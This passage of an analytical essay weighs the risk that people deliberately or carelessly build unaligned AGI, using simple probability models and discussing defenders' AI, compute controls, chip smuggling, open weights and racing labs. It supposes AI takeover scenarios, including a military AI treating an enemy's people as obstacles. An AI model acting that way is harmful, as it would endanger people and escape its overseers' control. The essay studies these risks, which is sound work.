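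Shared doubt also makes it very hard to be confident that the risk is tiny. Someone whose best guess for *a* is one in five million would get a risk of 0.1% for the same 100,000 people. But if she also thinks there is a 5% chance that *a* is really 1%, her total risk is about 5%, nearly all of it from the chance that her best guess is far too low. To get below 1%, she has to be about 99% sure that *a* isn't high, and the evidence about successionists is nowhere near good enough to justify that.

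People also influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Bostrom notes that after one person had blown up a city with an easy bomb, the idea would be on everyone's mind. A well-publicised attempt to build hostile AI could inspire imitators. It could also lead governments to restrict access, which would reduce *N*.

### An attempt is not a success

Most people who tried to build hostile AI would probably fail. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a leader who wanted an apocalypse, but the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo was harmless. To allow for failure, we can multiply *sa* by *c*, the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe. With *s* at 5%, *a* at 1% and *c* at 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.5% for 1,000 people and 39% for 100,000. We would expect about 50 attempts from the larger group, and defenders with a 99% chance of stopping each one would still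 have more than a one in three chance of missing at least one.

Uncertainty about *c* is also shared across attempts, because *c* depends on how dangerous AGI is and how good the defences are. If an unaligned AGI can't overcome the defences, the fiftieth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first, but if it can, the first competent attempt might succeed.

Deliberate builders have one advantage over other developers if nobody knows how to align an AGI. Those who don't care what it values can build an unaligned one without solving alignment. A successionist who insists on a worthy successor would still have to solve it.

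The model supports the proliferation argument's premise that somebody will eventually build an unaligned AGI, provided that a great many people can build one and nothing stops them. It doesn't show that an unaligned AGI would kill everyone, or that whoever first has an aligned AGI must forcibly prevent others from building an unaligned one. Those conclusions depend on what other people could do in the meantime.

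### Defenders would have stronger AI

By the time a small group can get an AGI, companies and governments should have better ones, and far more of them. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Someone with a few dozen rented chips could run only a tiny fraction of that number. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes aligned AIs can use this kind of lead to keep misaligned ones weak.

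It is uncertain how long a lead the defenders would have. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Raschka puts 95 days behind on general ability. Both figures could be right, since a model can lag further in hacking than in general ability.

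The Firefox test shows why a lead may not be enough for defenders. They had already found the flaws and written fixes, but a freely available model produced working attacks before the fixes reached users. Software companies can shorten that delay. Protecting eight billion people from a new virus would take much longer, however quickly an AI designed the vaccine, because someone would still have to manufacture and administer it.

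Defenders' AI also has to be aligned, because a company that can't control its stronger AGI adds to the danger. And the people in charge have to want to use it. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton saying "we should not resist succession". Sutton doesn't run a lab's defences, but a colleague who ran them and shared his view might do a lot of harm by responding slowly.

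If defence works, it undermines two premises of the proliferation argument. An unaligned AGI above a certain level of ability wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, because the outcome would also depend on its surroundings. No one would need a pivotal act either, because aligned AIs could continue ordinary policing indefinitely. Counting on defence before anyone has an aligned AGI would be a mistake, but so would counting on a pivotal act, which also requires one.

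### Restricting computing power

Governments could also try to limit how many people are able to build AGI. Frontier training is a good target because it is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Li and Bye say that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a specialised component, limits how many AI chips companies can make. A government that controlled the supply of such parts would have considerable influence over who could train the largest models.

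Regulating AI by computation gets harder as chips accumulate. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate, there will be about 36 times as much in three years, and a share that looks negligible today will be enough for a serious project. Many laws regulate any model whose training computation exceeds a threshold. Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to either regulate a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would be reasonable if only the newest models were dangerous, but an AGI that could kill everyone would stay dangerous after better ones appeared.

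Smugglers also get around existing controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Those chips are enough for thousands of small projects, although the buyers presumably wanted them for ordinary business.

Limits on training do little to control models that are already public. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and modifying a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A policy meant to stop people from deliberately building hostile AI would therefore have to prevent developers from releasing an AGI's weights and thieves from stealing them. There is little sign of such a policy yet. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. That decision concerned today's models, which have many harmless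 uses, and officials might decide differently about an AGI.

The proliferation argument assumes that the means of building AGI will spread, which restrictions are meant to stop. Yudkowsky replies that restraint only gains time unless progress stops everywhere. He may be right about restraint by a few companies, but the extra time is valuable if people use it to strengthen defences or learn how to align AI. MIRI's own hope for an aggressive international policy also depends on restrictions lasting a long time.

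Bostrom imagines a world where nuclear bombs are easy to make, and governments search homes, reward informants and monitor everyone to stop people from making them. If a dangerous AGI could run on a few dozen chips, enforcing limits on it might involve similar measures. Governments can regulate a handful of data centres without that kind of intrusion, so it would be much better to act while AGI still requires data centres.

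### Careless builders may come first

Bengio says that once people know how to build AGI, the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone to build one deliberately. The first to discover the method will most likely be a large company that can afford billions of dollars of experiments. Testing the method probably means building the AGI. If nobody has solved alignment by then, that company could cause a catastrophe before any successionist has access to the method.

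Bengio describes unintended disaster as the broader and less well understood danger. His examples are armed forces that want agents for cyberwar and companies that give their systems more independence to gain a competitive advantage. A military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computers might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles.

Bostrom distinguishes the danger of a bomb that is easy to make, which comes from the rare person who wants to use it, from the danger of global warming, which comes from ordinary people with ordinary reasons to burn fuel. Racing to build AGI is more like global warming, since money, prestige and fear of rivals could lead almost anyone in charge of a lab to take the risk, even if they don't want to harm anyone.

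Deliberate builders add less to the total risk if careless builders might cause a catastrophe first. Suppose careless builders have a 50% chance of causing one while AGI is still expensive and, if they don't, deliberate builders have a 39% chance of causing one after it becomes cheap. The total risk is 50% + 0.5 × 39%, or about 70%. Removing the deliberate builders would lower it to 50%, while removing the careless ones would lower it to 39%. With these invented numbers, it makes sense to prioritize carelessness, which is also the more immediate problem.

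The proliferation argument still holds despite this reply, because somebody can still build an unaligned AGI by accident. But the reply changes which measures would help. Careless builders want to survive, so better evidence of danger, slower competition and a good alignment method could all change what they do. A company that could prevent disaster by publishing such a method would not need to attack its rivals.

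Some people would still want to build a hostile AGI after that, and they could use the published method to make it pursue their goal. People would have to maintain the defences or limits on access for as long as anyone could build an AGI. Because so few people would want to misuse one, others might come to doubt that the precautions were worthwhile.
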